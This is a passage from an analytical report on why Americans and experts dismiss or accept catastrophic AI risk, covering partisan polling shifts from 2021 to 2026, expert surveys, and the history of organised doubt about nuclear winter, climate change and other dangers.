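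But the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war invited this answer, and people's stated reasons may be justifications they thought of afterwards. Some of these respondents may not have been dismissing AI risk at all, since a person can rank it below nuclear war and still want strict rules on AI. The other 64% did not mention other priorities, so their answers do not show what they thought of climate change or nuclear war.

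Rethink Priorities did not report how the reasons varied by party. It found few differences between demographic groups other than age, but its sample was too small to detect even fairly large ones. Among the younger half of respondents, 43% said other priorities mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half. Young people and Democrats are both more likely than other Americans to worry about climate change, so the respondents who named it probably leaned Democratic, though this is only an inference.

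In the original poll, adults under 25 were the most likely to disagree with the statement, even though adults under 30 had been the most concerned about AI ending humanity in YouGov's poll two months earlier. The two results are compatible if many young people fear AI but object to ranking it with dangers they consider more urgent.

Many of the remaining reasons were about AI itself. One respondent pointed out that Siri could not take dictation reliably, and another recalled writing a paper on the dangers of AI in 1984. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to communicate AI risk, attribute some of the public's indifference to exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when each gain builds on the last. Someone with this bias could see a weak AI system today and think a dangerous one is very far off. The bias could also make people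 underestimate a new epidemic, but it doesn't explain why they would dismiss nuclear war.

### Critics of hype and enthusiasts

Public figures who play down extinction by AI fall into two camps that disagree about almost everything else. One regards the danger as hype that distracts from the harm AI already does. Timnit Gebru holds a version of this view, as do Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, whose 2023 essay in *Scientific American* urged readers to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype". The editors of *Nature* took a similar position that year, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". These critics generally want governments to do more about bias, surveillance and misinformation.

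The other camp expects AI's benefits to outweigh its dangers and sees heavy regulation as the bigger threat. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe this camp's political influence in the United States. After Republican leaders twice failed to get Congress to block states from regulating AI, President Trump told David Sacks, an AI investor serving as a White House adviser, to help draft a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, another AI investor, soon released its own proposal to Congress. People who want light rules may still think catastrophe is possible, but their position can amount to dismissal in practice if it means doing nothing about the risk.

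Yann LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, and his views on regulation are closer to those of the enthusiasts. He bases this estimate on a technical judgement about AI, so a person could agree with it without sharing the investors' opinions on government.

The two positions are less directly opposed among the public. In its 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities asked about half the respondents to rate their agreement with statements about AI from −3 to +3.

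| Position | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI raises ethical problems such as bias and loss of privacy | 1.4 |
| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethical problems matter more than speculative dangers | 1.0 |
| Developers should speed up AI to gain its benefits | −0.3 |

People who agreed that ethical problems matter more than speculative dangers also tended to agree that AI poses significant danger. Ordinary people whose views resemble Gebru's or Hanna's are therefore usually worried about AI in general, and it would be a mistake to count them as dismissers. People who agreed more with speeding up AI tended to agree less with the other three statements. A habit of agreeing with statements could have strengthened the links among those three, but it would not make their links with speeding up AI negative.

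Hoes and Gilardi found little support in their experiments for the critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Each participant in the main groups read five news headlines with opening paragraphs, all on one topic: AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely that was and how much impact it would have.

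In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them, though this effect was weaker in the third experiment. The only apparent sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where ratings of the impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this fall did not recur in the third. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

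Hoes and Gilardi did not test the effects of months of coverage. Critics such as the *Nature* editors also care about what governments and journalists spend their time on, which an experiment on members of the public cannot measure.

### AI researchers who doubt the danger

AI experts disagree with each other as sharply as the public does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranging from LeCun's near zero to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99%. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 took part in the survey. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth did safety research.

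The respondents' answers tended to cluster into two sets of beliefs. People with the first set saw AI as a controllable tool. They expected future systems to have no goals of their own, thought people could always switch them off, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. They also wanted AI that outperforms the best human scientists to arrive sooner. People with the second set saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

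The doubters knew less about safety research. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than the others about the practical side of machine learning.

Field suggests that some doubt comes from unfamiliarity with safety arguments. But it is just as plausible that concern leads to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The links were also modest. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, or about 5% of the variance. Most of the safety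 researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study, and their answers differed so much from everyone else's that this group may have produced part of the pattern.

Field also had participants read a short passage, which for most was a warning about AI or technology in general. Their opinions hardly changed, and neither did those of the forecasters who spent weeks discussing AI risk. A short passage is a weak test, but it should have had some effect if people dismissed AI risk mainly because it was unfamiliar.

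Many of the doubters did not dismiss the risk entirely. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth held both views. Field did not ask about other catastrophes. But believing that people can switch off a misbehaving machine is no reason to doubt a climate model or a warning about a virus, so experts who dismiss AI risk on these grounds need not dismiss the other risks.

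## How party lines on AI moved from 2021 to 2026

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the national results. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) compares the parties, counting independents who lean towards a party as its supporters. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

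| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | about 46% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |

The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate based on Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*, which reports a gap of about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023. The 2023 gap is slightly lower in Anderson and Bishop's figures, at 13 points.

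Concern rose steeply in both parties between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT made AI familiar. It then fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats. The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and June 2026, so it does not show this split.

Pew's question about whether people are more concerned than excited about AI doesn't reliably show who dismisses the risk of an AI catastrophe, since a person can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear where the technology is heading. In 2023, 61% of Americans aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited, compared with 42% of those under 30, but in YouGov's poll that year younger people were more likely to worry about AI ending humanity.

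Young adults have since caught up, and 55% of them were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026. They lean Democratic, so their growing concern may explain some of the rise among Democrats, but probably not much. If the share of people under 30 were ten percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, the 13-point rise in young adults' concern since 2023 would by itself shift the partisan gap by only 1.3 points.

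### Trust and the change of president

Trust in government changed faster than concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
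|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Democrats went from trusting the government on AI 16 points more than Republicans did to trusting it 13 points less. Much of this shift probably reflects how people judge whoever is in power, like Democrats' lack of confidence in Trump's decisions about nuclear weapons. The reversal had already happened by March 2025. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats then trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats had not lost faith in regulation, since 54% of them trusted the European Union to do it in the same survey. Early in 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

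Elections don't change who owns companies, so the change in views of companies needs another explanation. In the 2024 Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations, Republicans scored OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, one point higher than Democrats did. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, and the gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X had widened too, Axios reported in May 2026. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that the big technology companies had leaned left for a decade and that most AI firms had now shifted to the right.

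Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of one point. It had angered the Trump administration that year by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This suggests that people judge AI companies partly by how they get on with Trump. But Republicans did not rate Anthropic much lower than Democrats did, as they might have if they were simply taking the administration's side.

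### What the polls asked in 2026

By 2026 Democrats were more worried than Republicans on almost every question about AI. The size of the gap varied a great deal, partly because pollsters asked about different things: how dangerous AI is, how fast it is moving, whom people trust and what they would give up for safety.

The figures in the next table on how fast AI is developing come from YouGov polls in May and July and an AP-NORC Center poll in September, which Labow (2026) summarises in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The figures on serious risks come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September. The figures on household jobs come from a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), and those on stricter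 rules come from another Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in Chinese in 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The row on safety and innovation comes from *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, and the last row from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). A positive gap means more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

| Answer | Month in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
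|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious | September | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| AI is developing too fast | May | 77% | 68% | +9 |
| AI is developing too fast | July | 68% | 56% | +12 |
| AI is developing too fast | September | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| Worried that AI will take a job in the household | June | 61% | 47% | +14 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | February | 74% | 61% | +13 |
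| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | February | 65% | 53% | +12 |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly | October | 80% | 61% | +19 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | September | 80% | 73% | +7 |
| It is extremely or very important that the US leads in AI | June | 34% | 54% | −20 |

The three results on the speed of AI are weaker evidence of a gap widening from month to month than they seem. The answers added up to 100% in May but only 89% in July, so the July poll probably let people say they were not sure, which would lower the figures for both parties. YouGov's July sample contained about 500 supporters of each party, so chance alone could move the gap by six points either way. The September poll came from a different pollster. The Republican figure does fall each time, which is consistent with Republicans becoming less worried.

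The gap on serious risks is also hard to interpret as dismissal, because it counts only people who chose "very serious". Many of the other 71% of Republicans may think the risks are somewhat serious. A week later, 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, so at least about a quarter of Republicans seem to want slower AI development without calling its risks very serious.

AP-NORC's poll offers the best evidence that the party gap depends on what is asked, because the same 2,140 people answered every question. The parties were 22 points apart on whether AI is developing too fast. But similar shares of each said that keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation should be high priorities for the government, and about eight in ten adults said so about human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay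 and Sanders, 2026) also reports that Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with countries like China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. Hardly anyone objects to human control in principle, but saying that AI is moving too fast comes closer to asking for a slowdown, which has downsides that the parties weigh differently.

Two earlier surveys found less division. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) reported in February that Republicans and Democrats in an Ipsos survey had largely the same views on the progress and promise of AI. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also described AI as not polarised, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. That difference could matter if people come to associate warnings about AI with scientists, as they do with climate change.

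### The China question

Many Americans want AI to be safe and also want the United States to stay ahead. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 24 to 27 September, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). At least half of the sample therefore held both views. Poll results vary with how the questions make people choose between the two.

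Large majorities prefer careful AI development to faster development. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025 eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Neither question included a warning that being careful would lose the United States its lead, so people could choose safety and assume they would keep both.

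*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to the Politico Poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. Some of them presumably believe AI could destroy humanity and still oppose slowing down, which reflects tolerance of the risk rather than doubt about it.

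But mentioning the risk of falling behind China doesn't always divide people. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found in April that most voters would accept stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead, and an earlier poll reported by TIME found that both parties favoured some limits on AI despite the argument about China. Rules may sound like a smaller sacrifice than a slowdown. Between April and September, people may also have become more worried about China or more aware of the president's views.

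Republicans care more than Democrats about American leadership in AI, even though they are less likely to think China is already ahead. In the Pew survey of June 2026, 30% of Republicans thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, compared with 43% of Democrats. Age mattered even more than party, with 56% of people aged 65 or over and 26% of those under 30 calling American leadership extremely or very important. Since older Americans are more likely to be Republicans, part of the partisan gap on leadership may be due to age.

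### Trump's influence

Republicans' concern about AI fell by nine points on Pew's question between 2023 and June 2025, a period in which Trump returned to office and promoted the technology. We would expect that drop if Republicans take their views on AI from their leaders. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured some of them, and 44% of Republicans in its 2026 poll said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

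Trump's message has not been entirely consistent. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes an "all-gas, no-brakes" approach and says Trump attacked the "doomers" online in mid-September. Two weeks later he announced an agreement under which AI companies would accept voluntary safety measures, including third-party assessments. Other prominent Republicans disagree with him. Lange says Steve Bannon, a close Trump ally, had called for federal action on AI, as had the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

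Most Republicans have not followed Trump on AI policy. In May, Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three-quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies. The mid-September survey of likely voters shows that people who support Trump do not always support his position on AI.

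| Question, asked of Republicans | Share |
|---|---|
| Approve of how Trump is doing as president | 77% |
| Approve of how Trump is handling AI | 40% |
| Not sure about Trump's handling of AI | 42% |
| Put safety before innovation in AI | 73% |
| Think Trump puts innovation before safety | 42% |

At least 15% of Republicans (73 + 42 − 100) put safety first while believing that Trump does the opposite. This is hard to explain if supporters simply adopt their leader's opinion. But 30% of Republicans weren't sure whether Trump puts safety first, and people can't adopt an opinion they don't know about. His opinion could have more effect as more Republicans learn it.

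Democrats have had no clear cue from their party's politicians, whom Rothschild describes as having no unified position. Democrats' concern about AI began rising under Biden, so opposition to Trump cannot be the only cause, but it may be a growing one. In the September survey, 86% of Democrats disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and only 4% approved.

Neither party yet has a clear lead in voters' trust on AI. Rothschild reports a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. When AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither, 39% did so, while 21% chose the Republicans and 23% the Democrats. According to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of voters in a poll that ended in early June thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of voters put AI among their two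 most important issues. Party leaders may find it easier to change opinions that people rarely act on.

Trump's approval on AI remained low in November, at 26% of registered voters, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Low approval limits how far he can shift opinion in the country as a whole, but not among Republicans.

### Values and remedies

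The partisan gap may also come from lasting differences in values. Republicans care more about economic growth and rivalry with China, and Democrats care more about the environment and regulating business. In Sjöberg's Fresno study in the 1990s, people with hierarchical or individualist views already worried more than others about foreign attack. These differences explain the parties' disagreement about slowing AI development better than their disagreement about how serious the risks are.

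Values cannot explain the reversal by themselves, because Republicans presumably held the same values in 2021 and 2023, when they were the more worried party. But people now associate the warnings with different things. Republicans who were suspicious of a left-leaning Silicon Valley had a reason to distrust AI in 2021. By September 2026, company leaders were calling for a slowdown and more government oversight, which conflict with values many Republicans hold. Campbell and Kay's work on solution aversion would predict that some Republicans respond by doubting the danger.

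Solution aversion and elite cues are hard to tell apart here, because Trump also makes the argument about China. An experiment could separate them by describing the same slowdown to everyone, then telling one random group that Trump supports it, another that Trump opposes it, and a third only that the United States might lose its lead as a result. If cues matter most, Republicans should mainly respond to Trump's position. If values matter most, they should mainly respond to the warning about the lead.

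Questioning the same people repeatedly would also help. The polls drew new samples or reported only party averages, so some of the apparent change among Republicans may come from people changing party. If worried voters stopped calling themselves Republicans after 2023, Republicans would look calmer even if no one had become less worried.

### Compared with climate change

Republicans and Democrats are much further apart on climate change than on AI. In the Pew Research Center's March 2025 survey, they were 54 points apart on whether climate change is a major threat, and only 24% of Republicans said it was. Three months later, the parties were one point apart in their concern about AI in daily life. Even the 24-point gap on serious risks from AI in September 2026 was less than half the climate gap 18 months earlier. Republicans are also far more worried about AI than about climate change,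 and a majority say AI is developing too fast.

Climate and AI overlap in the debate about data centres, which house the computers AI runs on and use a great deal of electricity. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans wanted to limit their construction. That 26-point gap is wider than the one on stricter rules for AI, so the environmental side of AI may be the most likely to divide people as climate change does. But EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* compared concern about the environmental effects of several industries and found the parties closest on AI, 13 points apart.

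The reversal changes how party affects the overlap between dismissing climate change and dismissing AI risk. Assuming equal-sized parties and a constant 54-point climate gap, party alone would have created a correlation of about −0.07 between climate concern and AI concern in 2023, because Republicans worried less about the climate and more about AI. The correlation would have been close to zero by June 2025 and about 0.13 using the September 2026 question on serious risks. The AI questions differ, so the change of sign is more reliable than the size.

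## Organised doubt across several risks

Voters also hear some scientists, think tanks and investors argue that catastrophic risks are exaggerated, and a few of these have made that argument about one risk after another. The best-known example is the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank that operated in the Washington area from 1984 to 2015. It is central to *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

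### From missile defence to climate change

Three physicists founded the institute. Robert Jastrow had set up a NASA research institute, William Nierenberg had worked on the atomic bomb and later directed an oceanography centre, and Frederick Seitz had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Oreskes (2015) recounts in *From nuclear winter to climate change* that they first aimed to defend the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. Most American scientists and engineers opposed the plan because they thought it would upset mutual deterrence. The founders replied that experts were divided, so journalists owed both sides equal time.

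They soon used the same argument against nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the Earth. Carl Sagan and four colleagues had published it in 1983. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan then called for cutting the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 warheads. As the Cold War ended, the institute turned to climate change, and its founders published a book on the greenhouse effect in 1990. According to AlterNet, Seitz later accused climate scientists of "A Major Deception on Global Warming" in the *Wall Street Journal*.

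The table shows where the founders and two other physicists were prominent. S. Fred Singer had worked on American rocketry, and Edward Teller had helped develop the hydrogen bomb.

| | Supported missile defence | Doubted nuclear winter | Doubted acid rain | Doubted ozone loss | Doubted climate change | Doubted harm from tobacco smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seitz | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
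| Jastrow | yes | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| Nierenberg | yes | as a founder | yes | – | yes | – |
| Singer | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Teller | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |

Seitz had run a research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds before the institute existed. In a 1994 paper for the institute, he doubted both the threat to the ozone layer and the danger of second-hand smoke. Singer co-wrote a 1993 report, paid for by the tobacco industry, that disputed the US Environmental Protection Agency's finding that second-hand smoke causes cancer. He had also suggested that scientists who warned about ozone were after prestige and research grants.

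These overlaps are real, but they don't show how common it is for people to doubt several risks. Oreskes and Conway followed the same names from one dispute to the next, so they were bound to find people who appeared in several. To measure clustering, a researcher would have to list everyone who publicly doubted one of these dangers and count how many doubted the others.

### Opposition to regulation

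Oreskes and Conway think that the physicists' politics explain their doubts. The physicists had spent their careers opposing communism and saw government regulation as a step towards socialism, and each of these scientific findings seemed to call for more regulation. Singer wrote that without clear limits on regulating dangers there was "essentially no limit to how much government can ultimately control our lives". *From Anti-Government to Anti-Science* (Oreskes and Conway, 2022) argues that the doubters "doubted the science because they opposed these laws and treaties". This is an example of solution aversion in a small group of experts. Campbell and Kay studied the same tendency in ordinary voters.

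Money mattered too. Exxon-Mobil gave the institute $715,000 between 1998 and 2008. Matthew Crawford, the institute's executive director for five months in 2001 and 2002, later described having to "reason backward, from desired conclusion to suitable premise", as quoted in DeSmog's *George C. Marshall Institute (GMI)*. But the founders doubted nuclear winter before doing so could earn them any oil money, so funding cannot be the whole explanation.

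The explanation fits acid rain, ozone and climate better than the institute's first two causes. Oreskes describes all the disputes as involving market failures, in which businesses impose costs on other people. But nuclear weapons belong to governments, and missile defence was an enormous public programme. Anti-communism explains these causes more directly. NTI's *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (2023) found that some members of the US defence community worried that nuclear winter would make deterrence less credible, because an attacking country would also freeze.

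People could also support missile defence without doubting nuclear winter. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, a US government report to Congress, accepted that fires could affect the climate and presented strategic defence as part of the answer.

The historian Spencer Weart traces the division further back in Hamblin's *Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt* (2011). American physicists split into right and left in the early 1950s over the hydrogen bomb, and later quarrelled about radioactive fallout, anti-missile systems and the Vietnam War. Many also thought the campaign against nuclear power was badly mistaken. Weart suspects that this turned the Marshall Institute's circle against environmentalism in general. If so, part of the clustering came from old loyalties and resentments among colleagues, which the public did not share.

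The founders also took some dangers seriously. In 1987 Jastrow published an article called "America has Five Years Left!", warning that the Soviet Union would soon be able to dominate the world. The founders also supported missile defence, which makes sense only if they feared a missile attack. They therefore doubted one consequence of nuclear war without dismissing the risk of war itself. Their worries fit cultural theory, which predicts that people with hierarchical or individualist views will worry more than others about foreign attack.

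Free-market groups have raised alarms of their own. In the 1990s the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that also disputed climate science, began a campaign against Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* (1962) had warned about the pesticide DDT. Other campaigners blamed Carson for millions of deaths from malaria, a catastrophe they attributed to regulation. Oreskes shows that the charge is false, because the American ban left other countries free to use DDT, and mosquitoes were already becoming resistant to it.

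### Replies to the book

In 1983 Nierenberg chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee whose report, *Changing Climate*, recommended no immediate change in energy policy. Oreskes, Conway and a colleague argued in 2008 that he had altered the report's conclusions to play down other scientists' concerns. His son Nicolas Nierenberg, with Tschinkel and Tschinkel, replied in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (2010) that the whole committee agreed on the conclusions and that leading scientists would not have signed a report they did not believe. They added that an Environmental Protection Agency report from around the same time made more alarming projections but also found no possible short-term change in policy.

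They also cite a 1979 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise on defence. It predicted that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 2–3°C but called the uncertainties too great for far-reaching action. Nierenberg co-wrote it, so it is not independent evidence that other scientists shared his caution, but it does show that he accepted substantial warming as a likely result.

Weart thinks Oreskes and Conway cannot prove deliberate distortion in the 1983 climate report, but he finds their evidence convincing for an acid rain report from the same year, whose summary Nierenberg helped soften as the Reagan administration wished. The climate report being defended was also written before the Marshall Institute existed. Around 1989, Nierenberg wrote the institute a report that attributed global warming to the sun.

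The doubters had a better scientific case on nuclear winter. According to Shortform's *Nuclear Winter Theory and Merchants of Doubt*, a later model that included the movement of air cut the estimated cooling from 35°C to between 10°C and 20°C. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt the climate across much of Asia, while Singer expected it to disperse quickly. Singer was closer to the truth, and Sagan later admitted his mistake.

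A smaller estimate doesn't justify dismissing the danger, since cooling of 10°C would still ruin harvests. Johns Hopkins APL (2023) reports that scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be but understand the basic mechanism well. Nuclear explosions start fires, and under some conditions the soot rises into the stratosphere. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) describes new research using more advanced climate models, as well as a United Nations panel that will report next year.

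Martin (1988) argues in *Nuclear winter* that political interests seem to have influenced both sides of the dispute, affecting how much attention scientists gave the theory, some of the assumptions in their models and the criticisms that followed. Mark Carey, another historian in Hamblin's roundtable, accepts the main conclusions of *Merchants of Doubt* but has a similar complaint. He argues that the book examines the money and ideology behind the doubters but gives little attention to the social and political pressures on the scientists they attacked.

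### COVID-19

Oreskes and Conway extended their argument to the pandemic in 2022. They note that protesters mostly objected to mask mandates as government tyranny, without disputing the science. They see Donald Trump's reluctance to impose national measures as the product of a long campaign against government. Virology had few political enemies before 2020, and in their account it gained them when virologists' findings began to justify restrictions.

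The clearest link between organised doubt about climate change and about COVID-19 is the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank in Massachusetts. In October 2020 it hosted the meeting that produced the Great Barrington Declaration, which urged governments to let people at low risk live normally and build up immunity while protecting the vulnerable. The institute had also published articles that played down climate change. The link runs more through the institute than through the three scientists who wrote the declaration, who were not known for campaigning on climate and described COVID-19 as very dangerous to the old.

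Other groups that opposed climate policy did not need to play down the virus. The Competitive Enterprise Institute used the emergency to argue that many regulations had never been necessary, because they got in the way of tests and treatments, and this argument is more persuasive if the disease is serious.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, connects climate and AI more explicitly, treating people who worry about extinction and people who worry about the environment as part of the same opposition. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) describes a decades-long "demoralization campaign" against technology, under names that include existential risk, sustainability, the precautionary principle, trust and safety, and tech ethics.

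The Marshall Institute's founders would have found much of the manifesto familiar. It cites the economist Friedrich Hayek on the failures of central planning, and Oreskes and Conway trace the American campaign against regulation partly to his work. It also blames the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power, and Weart thinks the dispute over nuclear power turned physicists against environmentalists. It says that slowing AI will cause deaths, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Critics of the DDT ban made the same kind of accusation against Carson.

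Andreessen does not deny climate change, however. In the manifesto he recommends nuclear power as a source of energy without emissions and sees no conflict between technology and the natural environment, but he rejects restraint. He goes further on AI, arguing in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay published earlier in 2023, that a machine has no more wish to kill people than a toaster does. In a survey about threats, he would probably count as dismissing AI risk and might not count as dismissing climate change, although he treats the two movements as one in the manifesto.

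### Who pays to oppose AI rules

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It began with more than $100 million in commitments and supports candidates of both parties who favour light national AI rules over stricter state ones. Other backers included the investors Joe Lonsdale, who supports Republicans, and Ron Conway, who has long given to Democrats. Meta set up its own super PACs.

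These donors overlap more with cryptocurrency donors than with fossil fuel donors. Andreessen Horowitz had also been a major funder of Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, and the new committee copied Fairshake's strategy of backing friendly candidates in both parties.

The overlap with climate campaigns is mainly among free-market advocacy groups. In 2025, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Americans for Prosperity, founded by the oil and chemicals billionaires Charles and David Koch, both supported stopping states from regulating AI, after years of opposing climate regulation. This is weak evidence that either group dismisses AI risk, since an organisation devoted to deregulation will oppose most new rules, whatever their purpose. Donor records are also incomplete, because American non-profit groups can campaign on political issues without naming their funders.

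AI industry money also goes to the other side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

### People who fear one danger and dismiss another

Several prominent people do not fit the pattern. Russell Seitz, a physicist and a cousin of Frederick Seitz, attacked nuclear winter in 1986 for what he called its "notorious lack of scientific integrity", as quoted in bleu255's *1986 The National Interest fall issue with Russell Seitz*. Yet he takes global warming seriously enough to have proposed cooling the oceans with tiny bubbles, and his blog parodies a leading climate-denial site. His 2016 post there, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, also cites liberal doubters of the theory, including Al Gore, who reportedly thought it too uncertain to justify a change in nuclear strategy. Stephen Schneider, whose calculations helped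 lower the estimates of cooling after a nuclear war, spent decades warning about climate change.

In 1959 Teller told an oil industry conference that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could melt the ice caps and flood coastal cities. But in the late 1990s he signed a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty on greenhouse gases.

The combinations are just as varied for AI:

- Elon Musk built an electric car company to reduce emissions and signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but in March 2020 he called the panic over the coronavirus "dumb".
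- The broadcaster Glenn Beck, who has long mocked climate warnings, co-wrote a 2023 book on the dangers of AI and other new technology with Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a think tank known for disputing climate science.
- Steve Bannon pressed Trump to leave the Paris climate agreement in 2017 and now wants federal action on AI.
- Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who regard talk of extinction by AI as a distraction, wrote a well-known 2021 paper with two colleagues that criticised large language models partly for their environmental costs.

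The AI industry differs most from the older cases. Tobacco companies publicly denied a danger that their own scientists had recognised, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which warns about the systems they build. But warning of a risk does not commit a company to supporting any particular law. OpenAI's president pays for a campaign against strict state rules, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the statement.

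### From advocates to voters

The history of climate opinion suggests that advocates can connect issues long before voters do. Richard Nixon's administration banned DDT in 1972 with support from both parties. As late as 1990, a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed a law that used tradable permits to control acid rain. Oreskes and Conway cite research by the sociologist Gordon Gauchat showing that liberals and conservatives trusted science about equally in 1974 but were 14 percentage points apart by the 2000s. In 2021, after a change in survey methods, the gap was 34 points. The Marshall Institute and its allies began their work around the time this gap began to open.

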